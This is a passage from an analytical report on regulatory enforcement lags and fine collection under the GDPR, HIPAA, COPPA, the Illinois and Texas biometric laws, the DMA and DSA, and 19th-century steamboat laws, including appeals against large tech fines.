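| Highest shares | | Lowest shares | |
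|---|---|---|---|
| Slovakia | 6.84% | Netherlands | 0.03% |
| Bulgaria | 4.19% | France | 0.10% |
| Cyprus | 3.12% | Poland | 0.18% |
| Greece | 2.65% | Finland | 0.21% |
| Croatia | 2.54% | Sweden | 0.25% |

Ireland has the next-lowest percentage, at 0.26%. If the 1.3% is a simple average of the national percentages, Cyprus has the same weight in it as Germany.

The denominator includes complaints about matters the GDPR doesn't cover, complaints that the parties settled, and recent cases that may yet end in a fine. One fine can also settle many complaints about the same company, and the Board notes that authorities sometimes bundle complaints. All of this lowers the 1.3%, so it isn't quite a fine rate. The choice of denominator matters much less in Portugal than it did for OCR, where it changed the 2024 rate more than tenfold. PPC Land reports that the Portuguese authority opened 3,201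 cases and 2,037 investigations in 2025 and imposed two fines, which is 0.06% of the cases and 0.1% of the investigations.

noyb compares Spain's 378 privacy fines in 2022, about 2.5% of the year's 15,128 complaints, with the 3.7 million speeding tickets issued in much of the country that year. A speed camera finds the violation, measures it and photographs the number plate, while a privacy investigator may have to work out what a company's software does. noyb is on firmer ground when it says that authorities could handle unanswered requests for personal data and illegal cookie banners by a standard procedure, because those violations are easy to see.

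Different counting rules could explain some of the more than 200-fold gap between the Netherlands and Slovakia, but hardly all of it. A high fine rate is still a poor measure of how severe a regulator is, because it can come from many small fines. Slovakia ranks first, but its average fine in 2025 was less than the price of a good laptop. The Netherlands ranks last, yet it has the third-highest total in Alliance Risk's count, at €353 million, largely because of the fine on Uber, which came after the period noyb covered.

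### How a cross-border case proceeds

When a company handles data in several countries, the authority where it has its main EU establishment becomes the lead authority and runs the case. Without this rule, sometimes called the one-stop shop, a company could face thirty investigations into the same conduct. The case then goes through these steps:

1. A user complains, usually to the authority at home, which passes the complaint to the lead authority. An authority can also open a case itself.
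2. The lead authority investigates and shares relevant information with the other authorities concerned.
3. The lead authority sends them a draft decision, and they have four weeks to object.
4. If nobody objects, the lead authority adopts the decision. If somebody does, it can revise the draft, and the others then have two weeks to object again.
5. If the lead authority rejects an objection, it refers the dispute to the Board. The Board has a month to decide, or two in complex cases, with a further two weeks if it can't find the usual two-thirds majority.
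6. The lead authority has a month to adopt a final decision that follows the Board's.

The GDPR sets deadlines of weeks or months for most steps after the draft decision, but none for the investigation before it. It also does not limit how long the lead authority may consider objections before referring them to the Board.

Most cases never reach the Board. Between May 2018 and early November 2023, lead authorities circulated 1,436 draft decisions, 382 of them Irish, and adopted 990 final ones. By then the Board had adopted eleven binding decisions, two under an urgent procedure. But five of the ten largest fines went through the Board (three on Meta, one on WhatsApp and one on TikTok), totaling €2.57 billion, or 42% of CMS's total.

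### Where the years went in one Meta case

On 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR began to apply, noyb complained to the Austrian authority on behalf of a Facebook user. Facebook had put its data practices into its terms of service and claimed that it needed the data to fulfil its contract with users, so it could use the data for advertising without their consent. The Irish authority was the lead authority for the case.

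| Step | Date | Months since the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| The user complains in Austria | 25 May 2018 | 0 |
| The Irish authority opens its inquiry | August 2018 | 3 |
| It circulates a draft decision | October 2021 | 40 |
| The Board adopts a binding decision | 5 December 2022 | 54 |
| The Irish authority adopts its final decision | 31 December 2022 | 55 |

Nearly three quarters of the time passed before the other authorities could object to a draft. The dispute between authorities then took another 14 months, and carrying out the Board's decision took less than a month.

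In its draft, the Irish authority accepted Meta's argument about the contract, found that the company had not been open enough with users, and proposed a fine of €28 million to €36 million. Ten of the 47 authorities consulted objected to parts of the draft, including its position on the contract. The Board sided with them on that point, and Ireland fined Meta €210 million over Facebook and €180 million over Instagram, the subject of a parallel complaint. The 14-month process led to a fine for Facebook at least five times as high as the draft had proposed, and to a finding that the advertising itself had been unlawful. It is less clear whether the process changed Meta's conduct, because in 2023 the Board had to use its urgent procedure to order further measures against the company's advertising. Meta's court challenge to the Board's original decision was still pending when the EDPB reported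 on 2025.

On the same day in 2018, noyb filed a similar complaint against Google in France. The French authority decided that Google had no EU establishment with real control over the data, so there was no lead authority and France could act alone. It fined Google €50 million in January 2019, eight months after the complaint. The two cases differ in more than procedure, since the French and Irish authorities have different staff and habits, but a large platform case does not have to take four and a half years.

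Cases without a dispute have also been slow. Ireland opened its inquiry into TikTok's transfers of data to China in September 2021 and decided it 43 months later, in April 2025, without a binding decision from the Board. The Google location case took longer. The inquiry began in 2020, according to The Irish Times' *Irish data protection watchdog fines Google €403m over GDPR breaches* (2026), and the complaints behind it go back to 2018. The Board adopted no binding decisions in 2024 or 2025, which it takes as a sign of growing consensus. The Board may be right, but fewer disputes can shorten only the last part of a case.

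Authorities close ordinary complaints much faster. Ireland told the Board in 2023 that it closed complaints in 5.5 months on average, while Spain reported two months and Romania 18. These figures cover a large number of mostly simple complaints, so the few cases that produce most of the money from fines barely affect the averages.

One organisation, noyb, traces €1.69 billion of the €4.29 billion in fines up to 2023 to its own legal work. It overstates its role when it says that without its two biggest Meta cases "there's not much left" of Ireland's record. By noyb's own yearly averages, Ireland imposed about €2.86 billion in those six years, so about €1.27 billion would remain, which is more than Luxembourg's total including the Amazon fine. Still, if a group with a small legal team prompted two fifths of the money, the authorities were relying heavily on outsiders to find and press the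 biggest cases.

### The new deadline

In October 2022 the Board sent the European Commission a list of national procedural rules it wanted the EU to harmonise. The Commission proposed a law in July 2023, and the EU adopted it in November 2025 as Regulation 2025/2518, which applies from April 2027. The regulation sets common rules on which complaints authorities must accept and when the parties may comment, and lets authorities close some complaints early if the company has fixed the problem. Its main innovation is a time limit for the lead authority to produce a draft decision, normally 15 months, with up to 12 more for complex cases, or 12 months under a simplified procedure.

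In the Facebook case, the Irish authority took 38 months from opening its inquiry to circulating its draft decision. A 15-month limit would have cut this by 23 months, and the extended 27-month limit by 11. With the later steps unchanged, the case would have ended 32 or 44 months after the complaint instead of 55. The smaller reduction is the safer assumption, because any large platform case can plausibly count as complex and qualify for the extended limit.

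Critics doubt that authorities will meet the deadline, since noyb says complainants in Austria face long waits despite a six-month limit. Authorities may also lack the staff to meet it. In 2023, 57% of them told the Board that they were not properly equipped for cross-border cooperation. Privacy campaigners also objected that the text adds procedural variants to an already complicated system and gives companies a stronger position than complainants. Additional rights to comment take time, and a company can raise any missed step on appeal.

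A hard deadline could also lead an authority to investigate only the violations that are easiest to prove, or to close a complaint early because the organization promised to comply. Fine totals would not reveal either problem. Detecting them would require comparing what complainants alleged with what the authority decided, case by case.

The limit will come too late to affect most of the GDPR's first decade, which ends in May 2028. If a lead authority takes on a case in the week the regulation begins to apply, its draft decision is not due until July 2028.

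## Case histories of other technology laws

HIPAA's record can't show which condition made enforcement slow, because OCR's inexperience, late penalty procedure and low penalty caps all applied at once. Other technology laws come closer to isolating a single condition. The four histories below concern an experienced enforcer, a right for victims to sue, a central enforcer with few companies to watch, and a law that Congress rewrote after it failed.

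### An experienced enforcer: COPPA

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), a 1998 US law, requires certain websites to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from children under 13. It covers sites aimed at children and other sites that know a user is a child. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law, had pursued deceptive businesses for decades and had asked Congress for the law after surveying more than 1,400 commercial websites. The FTC brought cases before the rule implementing COPPA existed. Its *Children's Privacy* lists two from 1999, against the web host GeoCities and the investment firm Liberty Financial.

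The COPPA rule became binding on 21 April 2000. Within three months, FTC staff had reviewed children's websites, sent warning letters to those with problems, and sued Toysmart, an online toy shop, partly for collecting children's data without consent. The Toysmart case brought no penalty, and the first penalties came in April 2001, when three website operators settled for $35,000 each. The enforcement lag was therefore 12 months, compared with 63 for HIPAA's Privacy Rule.

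| Year | Penalties | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 4 | $135,000 |
| 2002 | 2 | $45,000 |
| 2003 | 2 | $185,000 |
| 2004 | 2 | $475,000 |
| 2005 | 0 | – |
| 2006 | 1 | $1,000,000 |
| 2007 | 0 | – |
| 2008 | 2 | $1,130,000 |
| 2009 | 1 | $250,000 |
| First decade | 14 | $3,220,000 |

The penalties up to 2006 come from a report to Congress, the FTC's *Implementing the Children’s Online Privacy Protection Act* (2007), and the later ones from Senate testimony, the FTC's *An Examination of Children’s Privacy* (2010). All fourteen companies settled. The FTC started much sooner than OCR but ended its first decade with about as many payments, totaling less than a quarter as much money.

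Larger sites also paid lower penalties per child. Iconix, a clothing company, paid $250,000 for violations involving about 1,000 children, or $250 each. Sony BMG paid $1 million for violations involving at least 30,000 children, or at most $33 each. The social network Xanga also paid $1 million, but its case involved more than a million children, so it paid less than a dollar each. The FTC has to consider a company's ability to pay and to stay in business, which may explain some of the difference. But a large site could still expect to pay very little for each child whose data it took.

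The FTC's experience is one explanation for its quick start. A related one is that it already had the power to punish violations, since Congress let it enforce COPPA in the same way as its existing rules on unfair and deceptive practices. Violations were also unusually easy to find. The FTC received few complaints but did not need them, because anyone could open a children's website and see whether the registration form asked for a home address. It learned of violations by Lisa Frank, a maker of toys and school supplies, from an advertising industry self-regulator that had already asked the company to change its site.

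COPPA offers a partial test of these explanations because it also lets state attorneys general sue. They could look at the same websites as the FTC, but none sued until Texas did in December 2007, more than seven and a half years after the compliance date. This suggests that visible violations were not enough to make enforcement quick, but the evidence is weaker because the states may have left the work to the FTC.

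COPPA enforcement started quickly, but its coverage was limited. The early penalties fell on operators such as a girls' magazine, a popcorn company and the maker of Etch A Sketch. The FTC brought its first cases against general-audience sites only in 2004, because it has to show that such a site knew it was dealing with children. In October 2006 Google, Yahoo and MySpace were among the twenty sites that children visited most, but none of the three paid a COPPA penalty in the law's first decade. Many of those visits would have been lawful, since a search engine doesn't have to ask users their age.

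The FTC concluded in 2007 that the rule was effective and needed no changes. It relied mostly on comments from website operators, parents and advocates, and acknowledged that those who praised the rule's benefits had offered no empirical proof beyond their own experience. Earlier, after the law's first year, the president of the Center for Media Education, an advocacy group, thought it had begun to correct the worst practices but needed stronger enforcement, according to Youth Today's *News Briefs* (2001).

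When the FTC wrote the rule, it also expected reliable electronic methods of verifying a parent's consent to appear soon, so it let sites that didn't share children's data use a simple email check until April 2002. Those methods didn't arrive, and the FTC extended the arrangement to 2005 and then, in 2006, indefinitely. By 2010 mobile phones and social networks had changed children's internet use so much that the FTC brought its next review of the rule forward by five years.

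COPPA enforcement had few staff in the years for which the FTC has published figures. The FTC (2022) reported about 9–11 full-time posts and 80 investigations in five years, an average of 16 a year. The FTC's experience let it start enforcing the law early, but a team of that size could examine only a tiny share of the websites that children use.

### Who may sue: Illinois and Texas

Illinois and Texas both require companies to inform people and get their consent before collecting biometric data, such as fingerprints and face scans. The laws differ mainly in who can enforce them. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act lets people sue violators themselves for $1,000 per negligent violation or $5,000 per intentional or reckless one, plus lawyers' fees. In Texas only the attorney general can sue, for up to $25,000 per violation.

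The Texas Legislature's *An Act relating to collection and use of biometric identifiers* took effect on 1 September 2001. News reports, including one by the Texas Tribune (2024), date the law to 2009. That date comes from a reorganisation of the state's business code, which moved the provision to a new chapter in April 2009.

| | Illinois | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance date | October 2008 | September 2001 |
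| First lawsuit | April 2015 | February 2022 |
| Wait for the first lawsuit | 6 years 6 months | 20 years 5 months |
| Known payments in the first decade | $1.5 million, plus one undisclosed settlement | None |
| Facebook (now Meta) settlement | $650 million, which a court approved in February 2021 | $1.4 billion, July 2024 |

In Illinois, the photo company Shutterfly reached the first settlement in April 2016, seven and a half years after the compliance date, for an undisclosed sum. That December, the tanning-salon company L.A. Tan agreed to pay $1.5 million. SecureIDNews' *Company to pay $1.5 million in suit* (2016) calls L.A. Tan's settlement the first under the act, probably because Shutterfly's had attracted little notice.

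Illinois saw few lawsuits for years, even though anyone affected could sue, partly because the act was ahead of the technology. Lawmakers passed it after the bankruptcy of Pay By Touch, whose fingerprint scanners let people pay in grocery stores, gas stations and school cafeterias. Facebook didn't begin suggesting names for faces in users' photos until around 2011. Christopher Dore, a lawyer at Edelson, the firm that sued Facebook, told Legal Newsline's *Ill. facial recognition law leads to wave of class actions* that the act "mostly sat on the shelf" and that national companies hadn't noticed it.

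Few people knew about the act either. Ferrero (2025), in *Clarifying Biometric Privacy Rights*, notes that it passed unanimously, without legislative debate and with little media attention. People can't sue over a right they have never heard of, and Facebook users could not easily tell that software was measuring their faces. According to Dore, the Facebook case began when Carlo Licata, a Chicago-area man, came to the firm, a specialist practice, with concerns about his privacy on the site.

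The act was also unclear about who could sue. It lets any "aggrieved" person sue, and until 2019 courts disagreed about whether that included people who had suffered no harm beyond the violation itself. This disagreement doesn't explain the lack of lawsuits before 2015 well, because in December of that year a federal court in Illinois knew of no judicial interpretation of the act. But an untested law is risky for lawyers who get paid only if they win.

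In January 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that the mother of a 14-year-old boy, whose fingerprint the amusement park company Six Flags had taken for a season pass, could sue without showing any further injury. *The Who, Why, and Where of Biometric Privacy Litigation* (Fensom, Lehmann and colleagues, 2025) counts 12 federal cases in 2018 and 173 in 2020, and links the rise to a series of rulings, chiefly this one. Lawsuits had started to spread before the ruling, but it probably caused the sharp increase that followed. *A Bad Match* (2021), a critical account from the Institute for Legal Reform, the US Chamber of Commerce's legal arm, gives 69 class actions filed in Illinois in 2017, 79 in 2018 and 161 in the first half of 2019. Cybersecurity Law Report (2022) gives more than 1,000 class actions from 2019 to March 2022.

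Insler's *How to Ride the Litigation Rollercoaster* finds that most of these cases concerned time clocks that scan employees' fingerprints, so they had little to do with the big technology companies. An employer that skips the written consent form leaves clear evidence, and its employees form a ready-made class of claimants. Private lawyers therefore concentrated on violations that were easy to prove, which may not have been the most harmful ones. For example, SecureIDNews objected to the L.A. Tan settlement because the company had suffered no data breach and, in the publication's view, had harmed nobody.

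The Facebook cases are the best comparison between the two states because the company and the conduct were the same. Facebook introduced its face-tagging feature in 2011. Illinois users sued in 2015, and Texas sued in 2022, although the Texas law had been in force since before Facebook existed. The Texas Attorney General called it the first lawsuit under the Texas act.

Texas settled 29 months after suing, while the Illinois case took 71 months from filing to final approval, partly because Facebook disputed whether a privacy violation counts as an injury and appealed the class certification. But Texas had the advantage of suing shortly after the Illinois settlement, as the Texas Lawbook points out, when Facebook's conduct was already well documented. Texas also relied on private lawyers for its public enforcement, hiring two law firms.

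The Texas and Illinois settlements were similar in size, at about $48 and $51 per resident using 2020 census figures. Both are far below what the laws allow. The federal judge in the Illinois case, *In re Facebook Biometric Information Privacy Litigation* (N.D. Cal. 2021), rejected a first offer of $550 million, partly because it discounted the statutory damages so heavily. The final settlement gave claimants at least $345 each, about a third of the minimum damages for one negligent violation. Only about 22% of eligible people filed claims, so the payments average roughly $76 per eligible person.

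The Illinois act led to product changes as well as payments, and a count of fines would not include those changes. Facebook agreed to turn face recognition off by default for users worldwide who had not opted in, and to delete stored face data unless users consented. Some companies withheld features in Illinois without having been sued. Insler reports that the act is believed to be why Nest did not offer face recognition on its doorbells there, and why Google did not let Illinois users match selfies with faces in works of art.

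Companies began to fight the act in the legislature once people were using it. In May 2016, a proposed amendment would have removed scans of faces, eyes and hands from the act, and the EFF, a digital rights group, warned that it would undercut the lawsuits against Facebook and others. Dore told Fortune (2016) that Facebook and Google were behind the proposal, which failed. He represented their opponents, so his account warrants some caution. The state did narrow the act in 2024. The Illinois Supreme Court had ruled in 2023 that every scan is a separate violation, which could have made an employer liable for thousands of violations per worker. The 2024 amendment reversed that effect by counting one violation per person, as the Workplace Privacy Report explains.

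Texas has also narrowed its biometric data law. Since January 2026, the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* has exempted much of the use of biometric data to develop and train AI systems, unless someone uses the system to identify specific individuals.

### One enforcer with few targets: the DMA and the DSA

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) sets rules of conduct for a handful of very large platforms, which it calls gatekeepers, to keep their markets open to competitors. The Digital Services Act (DSA) covers illegal content, advertising and transparency on online services, with the strictest duties for those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission enforces the DMA and supervises the largest services under the DSA, so these companies can't influence who regulates them through their choice of head office, as they can under the GDPR.

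The first six gatekeepers had to comply with the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) by 7 March 2024. The European Commission opened investigations into Apple, Meta and Google's owner Alphabet less than three weeks later. On 23 April 2025, thirteen and a half months after the compliance deadline, it fined Apple €500 million for preventing app developers from steering customers to cheaper offers outside its App Store. It fined Meta €200 million the same day for making users either pay for Facebook and Instagram or let the company combine their personal data for advertising.

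The DSA took twice as long to produce a fine. The first 19 very large platforms and search engines had to comply from late August 2023, and the Commission opened proceedings against X, formerly Twitter, that December. It fined the company €120 million on 5 December 2025, 27 months after the compliance date, over misleading blue checkmarks, a poor archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers seeking data. The part of the inquiry on illegal content was still open.

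By the end of 2025, the European Commission had issued two fines totaling €700 million under the Digital Markets Act and one fine of €120 million under the Digital Services Act. These are early totals, since both laws are in the first third of their first decade.

Having few targets makes enforcement easier, because the Commission doesn't have to find violators among millions of organisations. Its decades of enforcing competition law also helped, since several DMA duties resemble remedies it had sought in earlier cases against the same companies. It had much less experience with the content and transparency rules in the DSA, which may be why the first DSA fine took longer. The US government's threats of tariffs over Europe's digital rules may also have delayed that fine.

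National regulators supervise the smaller services under the DSA, and member states had to appoint them by February 2024. In May 2025 the Commission took five countries, including Spain and Poland, to the EU's Court of Justice because they had not appointed a regulator or had not given it the powers it needed. By then the Commission was already enforcing the DSA centrally, but parts of its national enforcement had yet to start.

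The fines were small relative to the legal maximum. The DMA allows fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide turnover, or about €36 billion for Apple. Apple's €500 million fine was about 0.14% of its turnover. Counting only fines would miss other outcomes. In August 2024, for example, TikTok permanently withdrew from the EU a programme that rewarded users for watching videos, 105 days after the Commission opened a DSA case on it.

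### A law rebuilt after failure: steamboat boilers

Steamboats carried passengers along American rivers from the 1810s, and their boilers often exploded. In 1848 the US commissioner of patents estimated that 233 explosions since 1816 had killed 2,563 people. Congress passed its first steamboat safety law in July 1838, which required owners to obtain new licences by that October.

Under the 1838 steamboat law, an owner or captain asked the local federal judge to appoint an inspector, who could not have a financial interest in making steam engines or boilers. Hulls needed a certificate once a year and boilers every six months, and a boat that ran without a licence risked a $500 penalty. The owner paid the inspector $5 for each inspection, so an inspector who refused certificates was turning away the people who paid him. The law didn't prescribe how to test a boiler or what an inspector had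 to know.

Congress replaced the system with the Steamboat Act of August 1852, which took effect in the main river ports in January 1853. It changed the inspectors' position in several ways:

| | 1838 law | 1852 law |
|---|---|---|
| Who appointed inspectors | A federal judge, at the owner's request | The president for nine supervising inspectors; a panel of federal officials for local ones |
| How they earned their pay | $5 per inspection from the owner | Annual salaries from the government |
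| How they tested boilers | As they saw fit | By filling them with water at one and a half times the permitted working pressure |
| Licences for pilots and engineers | None | Compulsory, and inspectors could revoke them |

Deaths are a better measure of the 1838 and 1852 steamboat laws than fines, because the main sanction under both was refusing a certificate. The 1838 law did not bring deaths under control, and in the early 1850s explosions were killing hundreds of people a year. Deaths on passenger steamboats fell after the 1852 law took effect, although contemporary counts were rough.

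The obvious explanation is that salaried inspectors with a real test were more willing to refuse unsafe boats. But the new law changed pay, appointments, testing and licensing together, so the fall in deaths can't show how much each change contributed. Engineers had also learned more about boilers since 1838, partly through government-funded experiments at the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia. Inspection did not prevent every disaster. In April 1865 the *Sultana*, which had a valid certificate, exploded on the Mississippi with far more passengers than it was licensed to carry, killing more than 1,100 people. A few days earlier, a local boilermaker had hastily patched one of its boilers, which was damaged.

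The 1852 law also left out several kinds of vessel, including ferries and towboats. Congress wrote it mainly for passenger steamers, where the worst disasters had occurred, and extended inspection to more vessels in later laws.

### What single histories cannot show

Conditions that favour quick enforcement tend to occur together. The FTC and the European Commission both had experience, existing powers and violations that were fairly easy to see, so it is unclear from their short lags which of these mattered most. An experienced regulator that had trouble seeing violations would be a better test, but neither case involves one.

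Illinois and Texas come closest to a controlled comparison, but they are only two states, and their records are not independent. Texas might have filed its first suit in 2012 under a different attorney general, or never filed one without the Illinois litigation. It is therefore hard to say how long a law that does not allow private lawsuits would go unused if no other state allowed them.

None of the four histories measures how many people broke the law without being caught. The steamboat record comes closest because explosions are hard to hide, while the other three laws deal with harms that are harder to detect. But steamboat deaths also depend on how many boats are running and how many passengers they carry.

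## What happens to fines in court

Large companies usually appeal against their fines, and in some countries nothing is due until a court has ruled. In Ireland, the authority has imposed about 200 times as much in fines as it has collected.

### Ireland's unpaid billions

*Fines*, published by Ireland's Data Protection Commission and last updated on 20 April 2026, gives the status of every fine the Commission has imposed under the GDPR. The table adds up the entries by year of decision.

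| Year of decision | Entries | Imposed | Collected by April 2026 | Collection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6 | €785,000 | €785,000 | 100% |
| 2021 | 5 | €225,261,500 | €261,500 | 0.12% |
| 2022 | 8 | €1,077,583,000 | €17,583,000 | 1.6% |
| 2023 | 7 | €1,551,782,500 | €1,282,500 | 0.08% |
| 2024 | 5 | €652,069,500 | €40,000 | 0.006% |
| 2025 | 4 | €530,773,000 | €125,000 | 0.02% |
| Total | 35 | €4,038,254,500 | €20,077,000 | 0.5% |

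The record looks quite different by number of fines, since the authority has collected 21 of the 35 listed, or 60%. Most of those who paid were small organisations or public bodies such as councils and universities. A single €17 million fine on Meta makes up 85% of the money collected, and the other twenty payments total about €3.1 million.

The large platforms went to court over 13 of the authority's 15 decisions against them, according to The Irish Times' *How Ireland’s regulators are taking action against Big Tech*. The exceptions were the €17 million fine and Twitter's €450,000 fine.

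Irish law allows this delay because a fine becomes payable only when a court confirms it. The company has 28 days to appeal. If it doesn't, the authority must still ask the Circuit Court to confirm the fine. The authority then sends a notice giving the company another 28 days to pay. If the company appeals, the authority cannot collect anything until the appeal is over.

Even uncontested fines can take a while to collect. The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission owed more than €4 billion in fines* puts the amount paid out of the fines imposed in 2024 at €582,500. That equals the sum of three fines the commission imposed between December 2022 and June 2023, on a medical group, an elder care company and the Department of Health. The figure is therefore probably the amount collected during 2024, which would mean the elder care company paid more than a year after the decision.

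The authority has issued two more fines since its April list. It fined Ireland's health service €645,000 on 2 September 2026 over its storage of paper records (Data Protection Commission, 2026), and Google €403 million later that month. These bring the total to about €4.44 billion and lower the collection rate to 0.45%. Google had also challenged its fine by 9 November, according to *Google challenges €403m fine over processing of user location data* (The Irish Times, 2026).

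The authority told The Irish Times that it considers none of the fines uncollectable. The collection rate would rise to 27% if the courts upheld Meta's €1.2 billion fine and Meta paid it. But the authority said that many of the appeals depend on WhatsApp's case at the EU's Court of Justice. WhatsApp went to the EU courts in 2021 to challenge the European Data Protection Board's binding decision behind its €225 million fine. The courts spent the first four years on whether a company may challenge such a decision at all. WhatsApp won that point in early 2026, so the argument about the decision itself can now begin.

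### The Amazon fine

Luxembourg's regulator, the CNPD, fined Amazon €746 million in July 2021, after an investigation that began in 2019 with a complaint from France. Amazon had used people's data to target ads at them without asking for their consent. It relied on "legitimate interest", a GDPR ground that lets a company use data when its reasons outweigh the effect on the people concerned. The CNPD also ordered Amazon to change its practices or pay €746,000 for each day of delay.

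A lower court upheld the decision on 18 March 2025, but the higher Administrative Court annulled it on 12 March 2026. The annulled fine made up about a tenth of DLA Piper's total for GDPR fines. The court found that two analyses were missing, according to Paperjam (2026), a Luxembourg business publication.

The first gap concerned fault. The EU's Court of Justice had ruled in December 2023 that an authority may impose a GDPR fine only if the company broke the rules intentionally or negligently. The CNPD had not examined this, understandably, since it made its decision more than two years before the ruling. The second gap was harder to excuse. The GDPR provides for milder measures, such as reprimands and orders, but the court reviewing the fine found that the CNPD had gone almost automatically from finding violations to imposing a fine, without considering which measure suited the case.

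The court did neither analysis itself, because Amazon would then have lost the chance to appeal against the result. It sent the case back to the CNPD, which can impose a new fine. The CNPD could probably show fault without much difficulty, because the Court of Justice has held that a company is at fault if it could not have been unaware that its conduct was unlawful, even if it did not realise that it was breaking the GDPR.

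Amazon still lost on the violations. The court agreed that legitimate interest could not justify the advertising, and it upheld breaches of the duty to inform users and of their rights to see, correct and object to the use of their data. Amazon now asks for consent, as both sides confirmed at a hearing in January 2026. In response to the judgment, the CNPD said that its main action had "borne fruit", but it is less clear what caused the change. The order and its daily penalty may have mattered more than the fine, and by then other authorities had also rejected platforms' reasons for advertising without consent.

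### M.D. Anderson and the stolen laptop

OCR's best-known court defeat began with three data losses at M.D. Anderson, a University of Texas cancer hospital. In 2012 a thief stole a doctor's laptop and a trainee lost a USB drive, and in 2013 a visiting researcher lost another. The devices held data on about 35,000 patients, and none was encrypted, although the hospital had adopted an encryption policy years earlier.

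OCR imposed a penalty of $4,348,000. An administrative judge in HHS upheld it in June 2018, and the Departmental Appeals Board agreed in February 2019. The hospital then went to a federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit. At that point the government conceded that it could not defend more than $450,000. In January 2021 the court vacated the whole penalty as arbitrary and unlawful, for four reasons:

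1. The Security Rule requires "a mechanism" to encrypt data. The hospital had one, and the rule does not say that it must work on every device.
2. The Privacy Rule forbids disclosing patient data, and the court read "disclose" as a deliberate act that gives the data to somebody outside the organisation. Losing a device is not such an act, and HHS had not shown that an outsider received the data.
3. HHS had treated similar cases differently. A burglar had taken an unencrypted laptop with data on more than 33,000 patients from an employee of Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles hospital group, and HHS had imposed no penalty at all.
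4. HHS had applied a yearly cap of $1.5 million where the statute set $100,000 for this degree of blame. It had admitted the mistake itself in April 2019, when it lowered its caps.

The third reason applies beyond HIPAA. When a regulator resolves nearly every case with advice, almost any organisation it fines can point to a similar one that paid nothing. A low fine rate therefore makes each fine harder to defend, unless the regulator has recorded why it treated that case more severely.

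The ruling binds courts only in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, but it gave organisations elsewhere an argument to use in settlement talks. OCR can still pursue a hospital after a theft by relying on duties that do not depend on who received the data. Its recent series of cases over missing risk analyses fits that approach, since the violation depends on whether the organisation has the document. OCR has not said that the ruling led to the series, and such cases were already common before 2021. In January 2025 HHS proposed rewriting the Security Rule to require encryption with few exceptions, which would close the gap that the court's first reason relied on.

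### Robocall fines that nobody pays

Some fines go unpaid without any appeal. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone companies and broadcasters in the US, fines people who make illegal robocalls. In March 2019 the Wall Street Journal reported that the FCC had imposed $208.4 million in such fines since 2015 and collected $6,790, or 0.003%. The Federal Trade Commission, which wins its penalties in court, had collected $121 million of $1.5 billion, or 8%.

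The FCC cannot sue to collect unpaid fines and has to ask the Justice Department to do so. Suing is often pointless, because many robocallers are small operations that have little money, work from abroad or close down when caught. Larger fines would not deter such businesses either, which is the limit of Polinsky and Shavell's model.

The FCC had more success when it relied on companies it could reach. In July 2022 it ordered US phone companies to stop carrying calls from a group that sold fake car warranties. The FCC reported that those calls fell by 99%. It fined the group almost $300 million a year later.

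### What appeals correct and what they cost

TikTok's challenge to its €530 million fine illustrates the argument for allowing appeals. The company argues that the Irish authority cannot impose a fine of that size because it is not a court. The Irish constitution lets bodies other than courts exercise only limited judicial powers, and TikTok says these fines "cannot be said to be of a limited nature", according to The Irish Times' *TikTok given High Court permission to challenge €530m fine* (2025). Ireland's rule that a court must confirm every fine probably responds to the same concern.

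The appeal also exposed mistakes by the authority. In June 2026 the High Court upheld the finding that TikTok had sent users' data to China unlawfully. But it found that the authority had wrongly refused to consider an expert opinion on Chinese law, and had not explained why TikTok's new privacy measures did not justify a different order. Arthur Cox's *The TikTok decision* (2026), a law firm's briefing, reports that the court cancelled the orders to change the transfers and sent that question back to the authority. The authority's chair, Des Hogan, acknowledged the court's criticism that the authority had not clearly explained how it considered some of TikTok's arguments, according to Euronext's *Irish regulator reconsidering TikTok data transfer ban after court ruling*.

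TikTok's fine is not yet settled. *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok's China data-transfer ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the court had left the fine standing, but *DPC Annual Report 2025* (McCann FitzGerald, 2026) explains that the judge upheld only the regulator's power to fine and left the amount for later. The EU's highest court is due to give guidance on calculating fines before the Irish court decides the amount (Newman, 2026, *TikTok to see more clarity on GDPR fine calculation from EU court*).

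Appeals can delay changes in conduct as well as payments. In Ireland, an appeal automatically suspends the fine but not the authority's orders, so TikTok asked the High Court to suspend the ban on data transfers to China. The court agreed in November 2025. It considered the risk to users limited and temporary, and the harm to TikTok almost impossible to quantify, according to RTÉ, Ireland's public broadcaster. The Supreme Court kept the suspension in place in April 2026, so transfers could continue throughout the appeal. Meanwhile, the authority had opened a second inquiry after TikTok disclosed that it had stored some European data on servers in China, contrary to its earlier evidence.

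The High Court did attach conditions to the suspension. TikTok had to do what it could to have its appeal heard by March 2026, according to Irish Legal News' *High Court*, and judgment on the violations came about a year after the company filed. WhatsApp's 2021 appeal is still open. TikTok's case moved faster partly because no dispute over a Board decision held it up, but setting a deadline in exchange for a suspension still seems an easy way to discourage delay.

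Companies with large legal budgets can also sue before there is a fine, whereas a county council facing a €50,000 fine would spend more on lawyers than it could save. In 2018 a man complained that Facebook would not give him his data from its internal data warehouse. In October 2025 the Irish authority sent Meta a draft decision with a possible fine of up to €430 million, and Meta challenged the draft in court. The High Court rejected the challenge in May 2026, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Meta’s challenge to DPC draft decision fails* (2026). Eight years after the complaint, the authority had still not adopted a final decision.

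Delay makes a fine cheaper too. At a discount rate of 8% a year, a fine paid after eight years without interest costs a company 54% of its face value. A court may also cancel the fine before then, as one did with Amazon's.

### Who holds the money during an appeal

Some legal systems remove much of this advantage by requiring the company to pay first, or to provide security.

| Regime | While an appeal is pending |
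|---|---|
| Ireland, GDPR | Nothing is due |
| France, GDPR | The fine is due, unless the court suspends it |
| European Commission, competition law | The company pays or provides a bank guarantee |
| US, HIPAA | Nothing is due during the appeals inside HHS; in court, the organisation must post a bond or other security to postpone payment |
| US, FCC | The company can pay and go straight to an appeals court, or refuse and wait for the Justice Department to sue |

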